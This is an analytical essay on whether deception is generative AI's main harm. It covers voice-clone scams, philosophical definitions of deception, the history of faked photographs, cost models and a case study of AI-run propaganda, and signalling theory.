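# Deception as the Main Harm of Generative AI: What Happens When Deceiving Others Becomes Cheap

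## The claim that deception is generative AI's main harm

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. Critics blame them for many harms, including lost jobs, copied artwork and surveillance. Some writers argue that the technology does most of its damage by making it cheap to deceive people. A forger or a propaganda office once had to pay for skill and time, and on this view software now supplies both for almost nothing. A person can accept some parts of this argument and reject others.

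On the morning of 14 May 2026, a fraudster called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from a number she did not know. He asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, then put on a crying voice that told her it was sorry. "IT WAS HER VOICE," Del Mastro (2026) wrote in *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony to the US Senate's committee on aging. The man claimed to speak for a Mexican drug cartel and wanted $20,000. Over the next five and a half hours, she and her husband sent him four payments totalling $5,400. She then called her daughter, who was at work and knew nothing about it.

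The callers probably used a cloned voice, but nobody has shown that they did. Leib (2026), in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, kept the word "suspected" in the headline, and the police were still investigating. The callers could certainly have cloned the voice. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech yielded a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. It also cites a Consumer Reports assessment of six cloning products, four of which required only a ticked box as proof that the user had the right to copy the voice.

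This fraud worked before consumer voice cloning existed. In 2015, Valerie Sobel of Los Angeles got much the same call and wired $4,000. *Authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are on the rise* (Jablon, 2017) reports that she too heard her daughter screaming and calling her Mom. The voice must have been somebody else's, and Sobel, terrified, took it for her daughter's. So Del Mastro's certainty is weaker evidence of a clone than it sounds. The same doubt applies to a Gallup survey that Arshad cited, in which 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake (a realistic synthetic image, audio or video of a person or event). Arshad pointed out that victims can fail to notice a clone, but they can also believe they heard one when they didn't.

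In most of the older kidnapping scams, callers picked an area code at random and dialled until somebody gave in, as a police captain explained in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017). A generic scream was often enough, but not always. One police sergeant heard a woman cry "Daddy, help me" and did not recognise the voice. Although he was badly frightened, he checked with his daughter's school before paying anything. A cloned voice removes that flaw, but the caller now needs a recording of the daughter and the mother's telephone number. The rest of the scheme, from the threats to the wire transfers to Mexico, is as it was in 2015. Whether AI made the deception *cheaper* therefore depends on whether we count all calls or only successful ones. Each call may take about as much effort as before, or even more, while each successful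 call takes less.

### What counts as deception

Philosophers dispute what "deceive" means. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. On this definition, deception has to succeed, so a scam caller whose target hangs up without being fooled has only tried to deceive. A person can deceive without saying anything, for example by wearing a police uniform when they aren't an officer. They can also deceive by saying something true in order to lead the listener to a false conclusion.

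The traditional definition of deception requires the deceiver to believe the claim is false, and one objection to this requirement matters a good deal for AI. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. He seems to have deceived her, even though he did not believe his claim was false. The philosopher Thomas Carson's revised definition covers this case by requiring only that the deceiver *not believe the claim to be true*. Somebody who has a model write confident medical advice and never asks whether any of it is right is in the same position as Michael.

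Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, about the world or about who is speaking. A person who posts accurate statistics from five hundred invented accounts, for example, deceives readers about how many people care.

The related terms misinformation and disinformation describe content, while deception is an act. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who means to deceive. Neither term matches deception exactly. A propaganda post that fools nobody is still disinformation, and people rarely use either term for a deceptive phone call to one person.

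Much of what annoys or worries people about generative AI falls outside the definition:

- Honest error. A woman forwards a false health tip because she believes it. She has spread misinformation and deceived nobody. A chatbot that invents a court case, with no one intending it to, produces misinformation in the same way.
- Low-quality filler. A website publishes thousands of machine-written articles to collect advertising money. Here the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit is useful: the liar, in a passage that Tweney, in *Lies, damn lies, and GenAI*, quoted, tries to "insert a particular falsehood at a specific point" in a set of beliefs, whereas the bullshitter does not care either way. Filler becomes deception when the publisher wants readers to believe claims he has no grounds for, or invents a human author to make them credible.
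- Satire. A synthetic video of a president singing opera, posted as a joke, deceives nobody who gets the joke. Someone who strips off the label and reposts the clip as news is doing something else.
- Truthful persuasion. A campaign's chatbot gives a voter accurate reasons to change her mind, and she does. No false belief, no deception, however uneasy the scale of it may make her opponents.

The boundary of the last category is unclear. For example, if a politician says that "some people" may pay more tax under a plan that raises everyone's tax, the politician has told the truth but still deceived the voters who relied on it.

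### Tarsney's broader definition

That example comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who thinks the ordinary notion of deception is unsuitable for AI. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) defines a deceptive statement only by its effect on the person who receives it, so the statement need not be false or intended to deceive. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs further away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity at large, such as what is on the public internet, and she has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

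Tarsney deliberately says "semi" and does not assume that the person knows everything, draws the right conclusions from the record or reasons well. An experimenter could therefore, at least roughly, put a real person in this position and find out what she thinks, which would be impossible with a perfectly rational and omniscient version of her.

For a yes-or-no question, the definition counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move a person's probability *p* further from *q*, the probability she would hold after seeing the evidence and thinking it over. If *p′* is her probability after the statement, this means it tends to make |*p′* − *q*| larger than |*p* − *q*|. Suppose a voter gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and her considered probability would be 0.6, a distance of 0.3. A message that lowers her probability to 0.2 is deceptive because it increases the distance to 0.4. A message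 that raises it to 0.8 overshoots but is not deceptive, since the distance falls to 0.2. Raising it to 0.95 is deceptive even though the direction is right, because the distance grows to 0.35. For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

Tarsney's definition of deception does not require intention, partly because philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions, and partly because a system that talks voters into backing an authoritarian is dangerous regardless of its internal states. The definition does not depend on falsehood either. If deception meant leading people away from the truth, or from the beliefs the evidence supports, then a system that hid real evidence about vaccine side effects so that people would reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe would count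 as honest. Tarsney wants to rule out this kind of paternalism, and so uses the listener's own considered judgement as the standard.

Judith Simon, another philosopher, also drops intent as a requirement for deception, partly for more practical reasons. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), she wrote that intent matters for blame, but the damage can occur without it and outsiders often cannot tell whether it was there. Dropping the requirement also makes it easier to hold AI developers responsible.

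Tarsney's account adds a way to describe harm that involves no deceiver, such as a chatbot's invented slander or a feed of individually accurate crime reports that leaves viewers with a very wrong idea of who commits crimes. To apply the account, one would have to measure people's beliefs before exposure, after exposure and after proper reflection. Tarsney concedes that doing this for a single model would take thousands of hours of human work.

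One drawback of the account is that it makes a good deal of ordinary advertising deceptive. Tarsney accepts this because the aim is to set a stricter standard for machines than people apply to one another. A harder case is a whistleblower who privately tells a colleague something true that the public record contradicts. She seems to count as a deceiver because she moves the colleague away from what the available information supports.

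The narrower definition fits the argument about cost better, because a lower cost matters to someone deciding whether to deceive, and a chatbot that hallucinates isn't making that decision. Tarsney's standard becomes useful later, where researchers can observe what happened to people's beliefs but not anyone's motives.

### Three claims in one

"Deception is generative AI's main harm" packs together three claims that call for different evidence.

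The *cost claim* is that AI makes deceiving people cheaper. Researchers can test it by comparing prices, working hours and success rates from before and after generative AI became available.

The *environment claim* is that cheaper deception changes what people see, believe and trust. This could be false even if the cost claim is true. If propagandists already had plenty of false stories but too few willing readers, producing more stories for free would change little. Part of the environment claim could also be true even if falling costs contributed little, since alarming news coverage of deepfakes might by itself make people distrust what they see.

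The *priority claim* is that the harm from deception matters more than the other harms AI does. It depends on the environment claim and also requires comparing deception with unemployment, surveillance, cyberattacks and other harms on a common scale. The definition of deception matters most for this claim. Tarsney's broad notion counts hallucinations, slanted marketing and many ordinary chatbot errors as deception, so adopting it makes the priority claim easier to defend even though the harms themselves are the same.

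The best-known supporters defend different versions of the claim. The computer scientist Emilio Ferrara focuses on cost, arguing in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) that the economics of deception are new, though deception itself is old. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci defended a version of the environment claim in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The late philosopher Daniel Dennett made the strongest claim about priority, calling AI-made "counterfeit people" the "most dangerous artifacts in human history" in an essay excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*.

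In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan grant that disinformation has become cheaper to produce but doubt that this will have much effect. The communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay dispute the environment claim for elections. Their *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results. *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance* forecasts that deception will instead become harder in the long run, because AI and cheap sensors will make lies more difficult to keep up.

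### From a cheap fake to a harmed person

Five steps connect the cost of a fake to its consequences: making, spreading, believing, reacting and checking. In the Martinez case, making the fake meant producing the daughter's voice, and spreading it meant getting it to her mother's phone. The mother believed it and reacted by wiring money. Checking came late and took one phone call, which ended the deception.

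The callers clearly understood that last step. They told Del Mastro to bring a charger, warned her that she would never see her daughter again if the line dropped, and listened in while she was in shops. They spent most of the day preventing a single call to the daughter, which a voice clone does not do for them.

The steps need separate treatment because the direct harm is roughly *N* × *r* × *b* × *L*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *r* the share that reach somebody, *b* the share of those people who believe the deception, and *L* the average loss when they do. In the older wave of kidnapping scams, the Los Angeles police counted at least 250 calls and losses of about $114,000. That is about $456 a call, which is surely too high an average because people who hung up had little reason to report the call. Lower production costs raise *N*, and a more convincing fake may raise *b*. But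 harm doubles when *N* doubles only if the other terms stay the same, and they may not. People have limited attention, so *r* can fall as fakes become more common. Those who have heard about cloned voices may hang up sooner, which lowers *b*. If one step limits the whole operation, lowering the cost of the others changes little.

The formula also leaves out half of the worry. According to the NeuroLogica Blog (2026), deepfakes both spread falsehoods and reduce confidence in real information, which are separate harms. To spread a falsehood, somebody has to make a convincing fake and deliver it. But people can stop believing true things just because they know fakes are easy to make, even if no particular fake succeeds or exists. A mother who has read about Martinez may hang up on a daughter who really is in trouble and calling from a stranger's phone, and a politician caught on tape can say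 the tape is synthetic.

Strictly speaking, only the politician deceives anyone. The mother who hangs up makes an honest mistake, of a kind that has become more reasonable, and her loss is a side effect of deception. It may be fair to count that loss as a harm of deception, but doing so complicates the remedies, because reducing one kind of harm can increase the other. The advice to hang up and ring your daughter is good and takes only a few minutes to follow. A general warning that any voice might be fake has a larger drawback, because it protects people from false calls by making them slower to believe real ones.

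## What it cost to deceive before generative AI, and what it costs now

Copying a fake has been cheap for a long time. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert published a series of pictures of the revolutionaries' supposed atrocities. He photographed the streets, posed actors separately as killers and victims, replaced their heads with those of real communards and painted over the joins. Habgood-Coote (2023) describes the series in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* and notes that a historian in the 1930s still took the results for real photographs of staged events. Appert had to repeat the work for every new scene, but a printer could make as many postcards as people would buy.

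Marginal cost, the cost of producing one more item once the operation is running, can mean the cost of another copy of the same fake or the cost of a different fake. Copies have cost very little since the spread of cheap printing, and email made them cheaper still. Generative AI has cut the cost of making different fakes, each of which used to take up somebody's time.

### Six methods compared

Photoshop let amateurs do Appert's work on a home computer. Many of its tools reproduce darkroom techniques, so they no longer needed a studio or chemicals, but a person still had to compose each picture. A spammer can write one message and send it to millions of addresses, but everyone gets much the same text, and a human has to answer anyone who writes back.

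Cheapfakes are misleading media made without AI, such as an old photograph with a false caption or a video slowed down to make the speaker seem drunk. They take almost no skill, but the forger needs a real photograph or video that suits the lie, and one isn't always available.

Before generative AI, only the troll farm, an office of people paid to post under invented names, could write something new each time and also reply. Its cost is hard to estimate because reported output varies widely. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 in 2016 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or two or three per employee. Press reports on the agency and a related outfit put the rate at 5 to 25 posts per worker per hour. Both can be right only if most of the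 staff did other work or the weekly count leaves out ordinary comments. The comparison below uses the hourly figures because they suit short posts.

| Method | Skill needed | Time and money for a new item | Volume | Can it imitate a particular person? | Can it hold a conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkroom retouching | Professional | Long skilled work, a studio, sometimes actors | Few originals, many prints | In a still picture | No |
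| Photoshop | Some practice | Shorter work, a computer and software | A few originals per person per day | In a still picture | No |
| Bulk spam | Little for writing, more for sending | Almost nothing per message | Millions of near-copies | Only by name or logo | No |
| Paid troll farm | Fluent writing | $0.06 to $1.91 per short post | 5 to 25 posts per worker per hour | Mostly invented people | Yes, while a worker types |
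| Cheapfake | Almost none | Minutes, nearly free | Limited by suitable real footage | Only by reusing real footage | No |
| Generative AI | Writing instructions | Under 1 cent to about 20 cents per short post | Thousands of different items per operator | Yes, including voice and moving face | Yes, with no worker |

Each older method in this table falls short on at least one measure. Spam can be sent in large volumes, but the messages don't vary. Troll farms produce varied messages but have to pay people to write them. A cheapfake costs nothing to make, but it isn't interactive, so a viewer can't ask it questions.

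### Faked photographs and the trust people put in recordings

Critics of the alarm over deepfakes find their best examples in the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who had passed off multiple exposures as photographs of spirits, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Newspapers kept altering pictures for decades. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine remarked that everybody faked. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

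According to Habgood-Coote, journalists of the late 1890s turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers then built a professional reputation for accuracy, and doctoring a picture became a breach of the rules, though it had not become any harder to do. He concludes that people who believe a photograph rely on a whole group of people to follow certain norms, much as someone who reads a thermometer relies on those who designed and maintained it. On this view, deceptive deepfakes make the practice of filming and publishing somewhat less reliable, but they don't change what kind of evidence a video is, because people already broke the norms by cutting videos misleadingly or showing them out of context.

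Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep ordinary testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes a tape settles a dispute, as when the White House recordings exposed Richard Nixon's lies about Watergate in 1974. More often, people speak more carefully in public because somebody might be recording them. Her main fear is that viewers will learn to distrust every recording, even if no deepfake ever fools them. People would then have less reason to tell the truth, because they could dismiss any video that contradicted them as fake.

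Rini argues that deepfakes may be worse than Photoshop, even though people have known for decades that photographs can be faked and still mostly believe one another. Video with sound grips people more than still photographs do. Machine learning can also mass-produce fakes, so a propagandist could flood the public with conflicting videos of one event. And when Photoshop made photographs less reliable, people could still check them against video. Those who doubted a strange picture of Joe Biden at a rally, for example, could look for footage of the same moment. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini told Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she was not sure people would have anything to fall back on after video.

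Her remaining reason, the speed at which recordings can be faked, bears most directly on how much effort deception takes. In 2016 a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had caught it, and journalists then found two videos of it, shot from different angles. The videos were persuasive because nobody could have faked two matching recordings overnight. Once somebody can, producing such videos proves much less.

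Habgood-Coote objects that Rini treats watching a video as a kind of seeing for oneself, when it has always depended on other people's good conduct. He may be right, but most of her worry remains. Norms restrain people who have something to lose, such as a photographer whose editor can fire him for doctoring pictures. That threat doesn't apply to the stranger who called Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez with what sounded like her daughter's voice. His reply is therefore strong for pictures published by an accountable newsroom but weak for phone calls and anonymous accounts.

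The record of past alarms does count against Rini. The New York World was wrong about photography in 1869, and so was the Whole Earth Review in 1985, when its cover announced the end of photography as evidence of anything. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* argues from this kind of history that people were rightly sceptical of pictures and written reports before photography and can be so again. Rini answers that nobody alive has practised living that way. News photography took decades to acquire its norms, and a society could suffer a good deal of harm while it waited for new ones.

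Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. He pointed out that deepfakes needed large sets of images, considerable computing power and often a skilled impersonator, and that a 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky had its head off-centre on its neck. Cloning a voice now takes three seconds of speech. But his argument about norms does not depend on the fakes being bad.

### Ferrara's seven shifts and four layers

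Ferrara breaks the change in the economics of deception into seven shifts:

1. Cost collapse. Instructions to a model replace skill in video editing, design or voice acting, so more people can attempt a deception and can retry until the result looks right.
2. Scale. One operator can produce thousands of variants of a message and test which of them people respond to.
3. Customisation. Operators can adapt open models, which anybody can download and alter, to copy the style of a particular institution or the paperwork of a particular firm.
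4. Micro-segmentation. Each small group gets its own story, so a public rebuttal may never reach the people who saw the version it rebuts.
5. Synthetic interaction. A program builds rapport with its target, answers doubts and leads the person through a fraud step by step.
6. Weak detection. Compressing or editing a file can defeat detectors and watermarks, and institutions often have no reliable record of where a file came from.
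7. Trust erosion. People caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake.

Cost, scale, customisation and micro-segmentation are differences of degree. Con artists and political canvassers tailored their stories to the listener long before AI, but each tailored story took a person's time. Detection was also weak before AI. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle sent Kodak's technicians photographs that two girls had taken of fairies they had drawn on cardboard, and the technicians found no sign of faking. Trust erosion is a possible effect of the other changes, so counting it among the reasons why AI is different assumes part of the environment claim.

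That leaves synthetic interaction, the best candidate for something new in kind. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run propaganda campaigns, notes that earlier social-media bots were repetitive and poor at conversation. Swarms of AI agents can now keep up stable identities while working towards a shared goal. Ferrara's thinking seems to have moved this way. *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?* (Ferrara, 2024) named realism as one of seven challenges and did not mention interaction. The 2026 list has a separate entry for interaction but no longer has one for realism. This is an improvement, since Hollywood could already make realistic fakes, at great expense.

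For a single victim, generative AI has only made conversation cheaper. A romance fraudster has always talked to his victims, and now a program does the talking for less. But no earlier method could send messages in the quantities of spam and also reply individually to everybody who answered, for months if necessary. Hiring enough people to do this was possible in theory but not in practice.

Ferrara also sorts the problem into four layers. Three of them are synthetic content, identity and interaction. Synthetic *content* is a false picture, recording or text. Synthetic *identity* attaches that content to a person, through a cloned voice, a forged document or an invented person whose accounts agree with one another across several platforms. Synthetic *interaction* adds dialogue, so the target can ask questions and get plausible answers. Each layer makes the one below more believable. For example,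 a forged invoice is easier to accept when someone posing as the supplier has just explained it on a video call.

The top layer, *institutions*, is where the harm from forgery falls, while the other layers are what forgers manufacture. Ferrara names four habits that easy forgery undermines: recognising people by face or voice, treating paperwork as hard to fake, having a person review important items, and expecting a correction to reach whoever saw the falsehood. In his most ordinary example, employees by 2025 were submitting AI-made expense receipts with the right logo, itemised purchases and realistic signs of wear, and firms were replacing a quick look by the accounts department with automated checks.

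### What a propaganda post cost in 2023

Ferrara describes the fall in cost but does not quantify it. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated it for short social-media posts. Musser asked when a language model would save money for people running an influence operation, an organised, covert effort to shape public opinion.

If a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts in that time, each post costs *w*/*L*. Musser assumed wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, based on Russian job advertisements and press investigations. Across those ranges, a post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

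Now let a model write the drafts and the worker review them. Reviewing is *a* times as fast as writing, so each draft takes *w*/(*aL*) in wages, plus *IC*, the cost of running the model. Only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, perhaps after a light edit, so the worker has to get through 1/*p* drafts for every post that goes out. A usable post therefore costs

(*w*/(*aL*) + *IC*) / *p*

and the model saves money whenever this is less than *w*/*L*. With Musser's averages of $0.44 for a human post and $0.01 for running the model, and with reviewing five times as fast as writing, each draft costs 8.8 cents in wages and 1 cent in computing:

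| How the operation makes posts | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| People write everything | $0.44 |
| Model drafts, person reviews, a quarter usable | $0.39 |
| Model drafts, person reviews, half usable | $0.20 |
| Model drafts, person reviews, three quarters usable | $0.13 |
| Full automation, every draft posted | $0.01 |

A model can save money even if most of its drafts are unusable. Dividing the inequality by *w*/*L* gives the break-even share of usable drafts as *p* = 1/*a* + *IC*/(*w*/*L*), or about 0.22 here. Musser was unsure how much faster reviewing is than writing, so he let *a* vary from 2 to 10, a range taken from studies of programmers. The average break-even share was 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.51. For a campaign of 10 million posts with three quarters of drafts usable, he estimated savings of about $3 million, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

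These inputs are uncertain because they come from a few reports on Russian operations. The dollar figures are therefore much less reliable than the conclusion that cheaper computing saves little while a person reads every draft. The reviewer's pay is about nine tenths of the cost of each reviewed draft. If half the drafts are usable, a free model would lower the cost of a post from 20 cents to 18, while removing the reviewer would lower it to 2.

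### Prices and unattended agents in 2026

Musser expected most campaigns to keep the reviewer, because the models of 2023 were too unreliable to post unsupervised unless the aim was just to distract people. That assumption and his prices are now out of date.

Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and Musser allowed 40 tokens for a post. GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens when he wrote. By November 2025, Google charged $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), so writing one post cost a hundredth of a cent. Providers also charge for the instructions the model reads. At the prices in *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on cyber defence, reading a thousand tokens costs half a cent with Claude Opus 4.7 and less than a fiftieth of a cent with the small model gpt-4o-mini. Musser's figure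 of one cent is still about right for a simple post from an expensive model, but it is far too high for one from a cheap model.

Agents use more tokens than a model that answers once. They work through a task in repeated steps, without a person directing each one, and reread a great deal along the way. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) measured the cost of agents that decided whether security warnings about software were false alarms. The cheapest set-up took a single round and cost 0.3 cents per task. DeepSeek's model ran for 27 rounds, used 270,000 tokens and cost 2.5 cents, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost 19 cents in a similar arrangement. If a propaganda agent did as much work as these last two before each reply, studying the thread and its own persona's past remarks, each post would still cost only 2.5 to 19 cents, compared with Musser's $0.44, and nobody would need to be at the keyboard.

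A second model can take over the reviewing. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of how well agents forecast world events, used DeepSeek V3.2 to judge whether answers matched, and reports a cost of under $50 for more than 10,000 queries, or less than half a cent each. If that replaces the reviewer's wages in Musser's formula, with his one cent for writing unchanged and half the drafts usable, a checked post costs about 3 cents. The model's judgement may be worse than a person's, but at that price an operator can afford to have each draft checked several times.

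*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes swarms of agents run on four subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. A troll on Musser's middle wage, working 160 to 240 hours a month, would earn roughly $875 to $1,300. At the providers' pay-per-use rates, however, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000, as much as a small office of trolls. These agents were doing research, and on one run they wrote more notes in a day than the research team could read in a week. A propagandist who insisted on approving every post would face the same backlog.

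Model companies can push the price of deception back up by detecting abuse and closing accounts. Musser estimated that each closure would take up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, costing the operator $6.84 on average. But the operator can switch to an open model, which nobody monitors, so monitoring can add no more than the extra cost of using a slightly worse model. If the open model performs 90% as well, that extra cost is less than $250,000 over 10 million posts. Nearly all of it is wages for people reading the additional bad drafts. If nobody reviews the drafts and half of the better model's are usable, the same calculation gives about $22,000.

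Musser acknowledges that his model leaves out several costs. An operation needs accounts that platforms don't delete and some way of reaching an audience, which may cost more than the writing. It also needs people to choose the targets, set up the system and check whether it works. The model leaves out some benefits too. Campaigns have often had many accounts post an identical message, a tactic known as copypasta, because repeating a claim makes people more inclined to believe it, but the repetition also exposes the campaign. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines using a language model to reword the message for each account. Musser's model might show no saving from this, since copying was already cheap, but the rewording makes the operation harder to spot.

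Propagandists don't always adopt a tool just because it is cheap. Musser noted that deepfakes stayed a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and that an agency whose departments gain status from their headcount may not want to cut staff. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) compared Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and found that political elites' adoption and use of AI for propaganda varied by country.

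### DC Weekly before and after AI

DCWeekly.org gave researchers a rare chance to watch a real operation switch to AI. The site posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, and belonged to a Russian influence operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had downloaded nearly all of its posts before the exposure, and in *Generative propaganda* (2025) they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

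Until 20 September the site copied its articles word for word from a few outlets, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little beyond the name of the source. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article from the first day carried a notice saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included GPT-3's remarks on its instructions, such as a note that the tone was critical of American support for the war. Evidently nobody was reading every article carefully before it went up. The operators had already dropped the reviewer in Musser's model in the year he published it, and GPT-3's remarks were published as a result.

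Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues chose a cautious baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and comparing against those months would have made the increase look bigger. Weekly output also rose significantly after the cut-off date. The operators may have changed other things in the same week, such as their budget or staff, and a study of one site cannot rule that out.

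The range of subjects also widened. The average score for how many topics an article touches rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Articles dealt more with guns and crime, and coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel did not fully explain the increase. The operators could now take a story from Fox News and have the model add the cynicism they wanted, or translate one from Russian state media. The model also scored source articles for importance, which presumably helped the operators decide what to run.

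To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Participants rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ratings of the site's credibility were practically the same. Since the study used only ten articles per period, it is decent evidence that quality did not collapse but weak evidence that it stayed exactly the same.

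Before it used generative AI, DC Weekly copied most of its articles for almost nothing rather than paying people to write them, so Musser's $0.44 is the wrong baseline for it. AI let the operators publish more articles, slant them as they chose, and keep search engines from tracing the text to its source. These thousands of rewritten articles were probably mostly there to make the site look like a newspaper. The operation's main purpose was to spread a dozen or so invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

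## How cheap imitation weakens signals of effort and sincerity

A site with thousands of differently worded articles looks like a newspaper because, until recently, somebody had to pay people to write them. Readers make a similar inference from a thoughtful cover letter or a detailed apology. They can't observe ability or remorse directly, so they rely on writing that would be hard to produce without them. Once AI makes such writing easy to produce, readers lose that evidence, even if nobody has lied to them.

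### Spence's model of costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). An employer can't see which applicants are capable, and all of them will say they are. A degree can still distinguish the capable applicants, even if it teaches nothing the job requires, as long as less capable people find it so much harder to earn that the job wouldn't be worth the effort. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is informative because it wouldn't be worthwhile for someone who lacked the quality it shows.

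Suppose a job is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and the employer hires people who send a well-informed letter. The time and effort of writing one equal a loss of 4 for a capable applicant and 16 for an incapable one, who would have to learn the trade first. Writing would leave the capable applicant 6 better off and the incapable one 6 worse off, so only capable people write.

If AI cuts the cost of a letter to 1 for both applicants, each gains 9 by writing for a job worth 10, so both write and the employer learns nothing from the letters. If AI instead halves the costs, to 2 and 8, the letter still costs the incapable applicant four times as much as the capable one, but he now gains 2 by writing, so he writes too. The letter would still distinguish them if the job were worth between 2 and 8, because only the capable applicant would gain by writing.

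| | Cost to the capable | Cost to the incapable | Who writes for a reward of 10 | Rewards for which only the capable write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 16 | Only the capable | Between 4 and 16 |
| AI cuts both costs to 1 | 1 | 1 | Everyone | None |
| AI halves both costs | 2 | 8 | Everyone | Between 2 and 8 |

So a letter that is easier to write can still be a good test for a minor job but fail for a desirable one, where people have the most reason to fake it.

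Employers can respond by asking for more work, but the burden then falls on capable applicants. Suppose AI reduces the effort of writing the letter to 2 units for a capable applicant and 4 for an incapable one. To deter the incapable applicant from a job worth 10 units, the employer has to ask for at least two and a half times as much work, which takes the capable applicant 5 units of effort. Each page takes her less effort than it used to, yet proving her ability now takes 5 units instead of 4. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses a formal model to show that this extra work can outweigh all the effort AI saves, even when employers still identify every capable applicant. The model also allows for evidence that is harder to fake with AI, such as a supervised work trial. But employers can run only a limited number of trials, and when trials alone can't deter imitators,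 capable applicants have to write more impressive letters as well.

### Mental proof

In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) apply this reasoning well beyond hiring. They use "mental proof" for any observable action people take to certify a fact about their own minds, such as what they know, want or regret. People need it most where reputation, contracts and courts don't keep others honest. It works through two mechanisms, costly signalling and proof of knowledge.

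Signals that take effort can reveal sincerity as well as ability. Suppose an application letter takes 4 units of effort to write. One applicant wants this particular job and would spend up to 10 units on it, while another is applying everywhere and would spend up to 3. Only the keen applicant writes. If AI cuts the effort to 1 unit, both write, and the employer can no longer tell who is keen.

The idea of a proof of knowledge comes from cryptography. A person convinces someone that she knows something by doing what she could hardly do without knowing it. For the proof to work, people who have the knowledge must always pass and people who lack it must almost never pass. A technical interview is a rough version of this, and AI undermines it by letting candidates who lack the knowledge repeat a model's answers without understanding them. Follow-up questions make bluffing harder, as long as the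 candidate isn't using a model to answer those too.

A sincere apology depends on both mechanisms. The person apologising has to describe what happened in detail, recognise the harm and accept that it broke a norm. Doing this well shows that they understand what went wrong, and the effort it takes suggests that they value the relationship. The apology fails if it looks effortless or gets the offence wrong. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar didn't have these effects, presumably because the writer had still done the thinking.

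Taken together, mental proofs from many individuals can also be evidence about a group. Someone who meets a stranger with the same obscure interest can infer that more people share it. People exploit this inference with fake accounts, as in the example of the five hundred invented people who post accurate statistics. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect that readers will discount sincere believers as well once they know how easy it is to create such accounts.

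*Deception as the Main Harm of Generative AI* argues that people outside trusted networks and institutions lose the most. In its example, a student in a developing country with no working accreditation system could once have got a reply from a busy professor by writing a thoughtful email, which showed both ability and motivation. Now anyone can produce a similar email from a short prompt, so the professor has less reason to answer. A student at a well-known university has other ways to establish her credibility.

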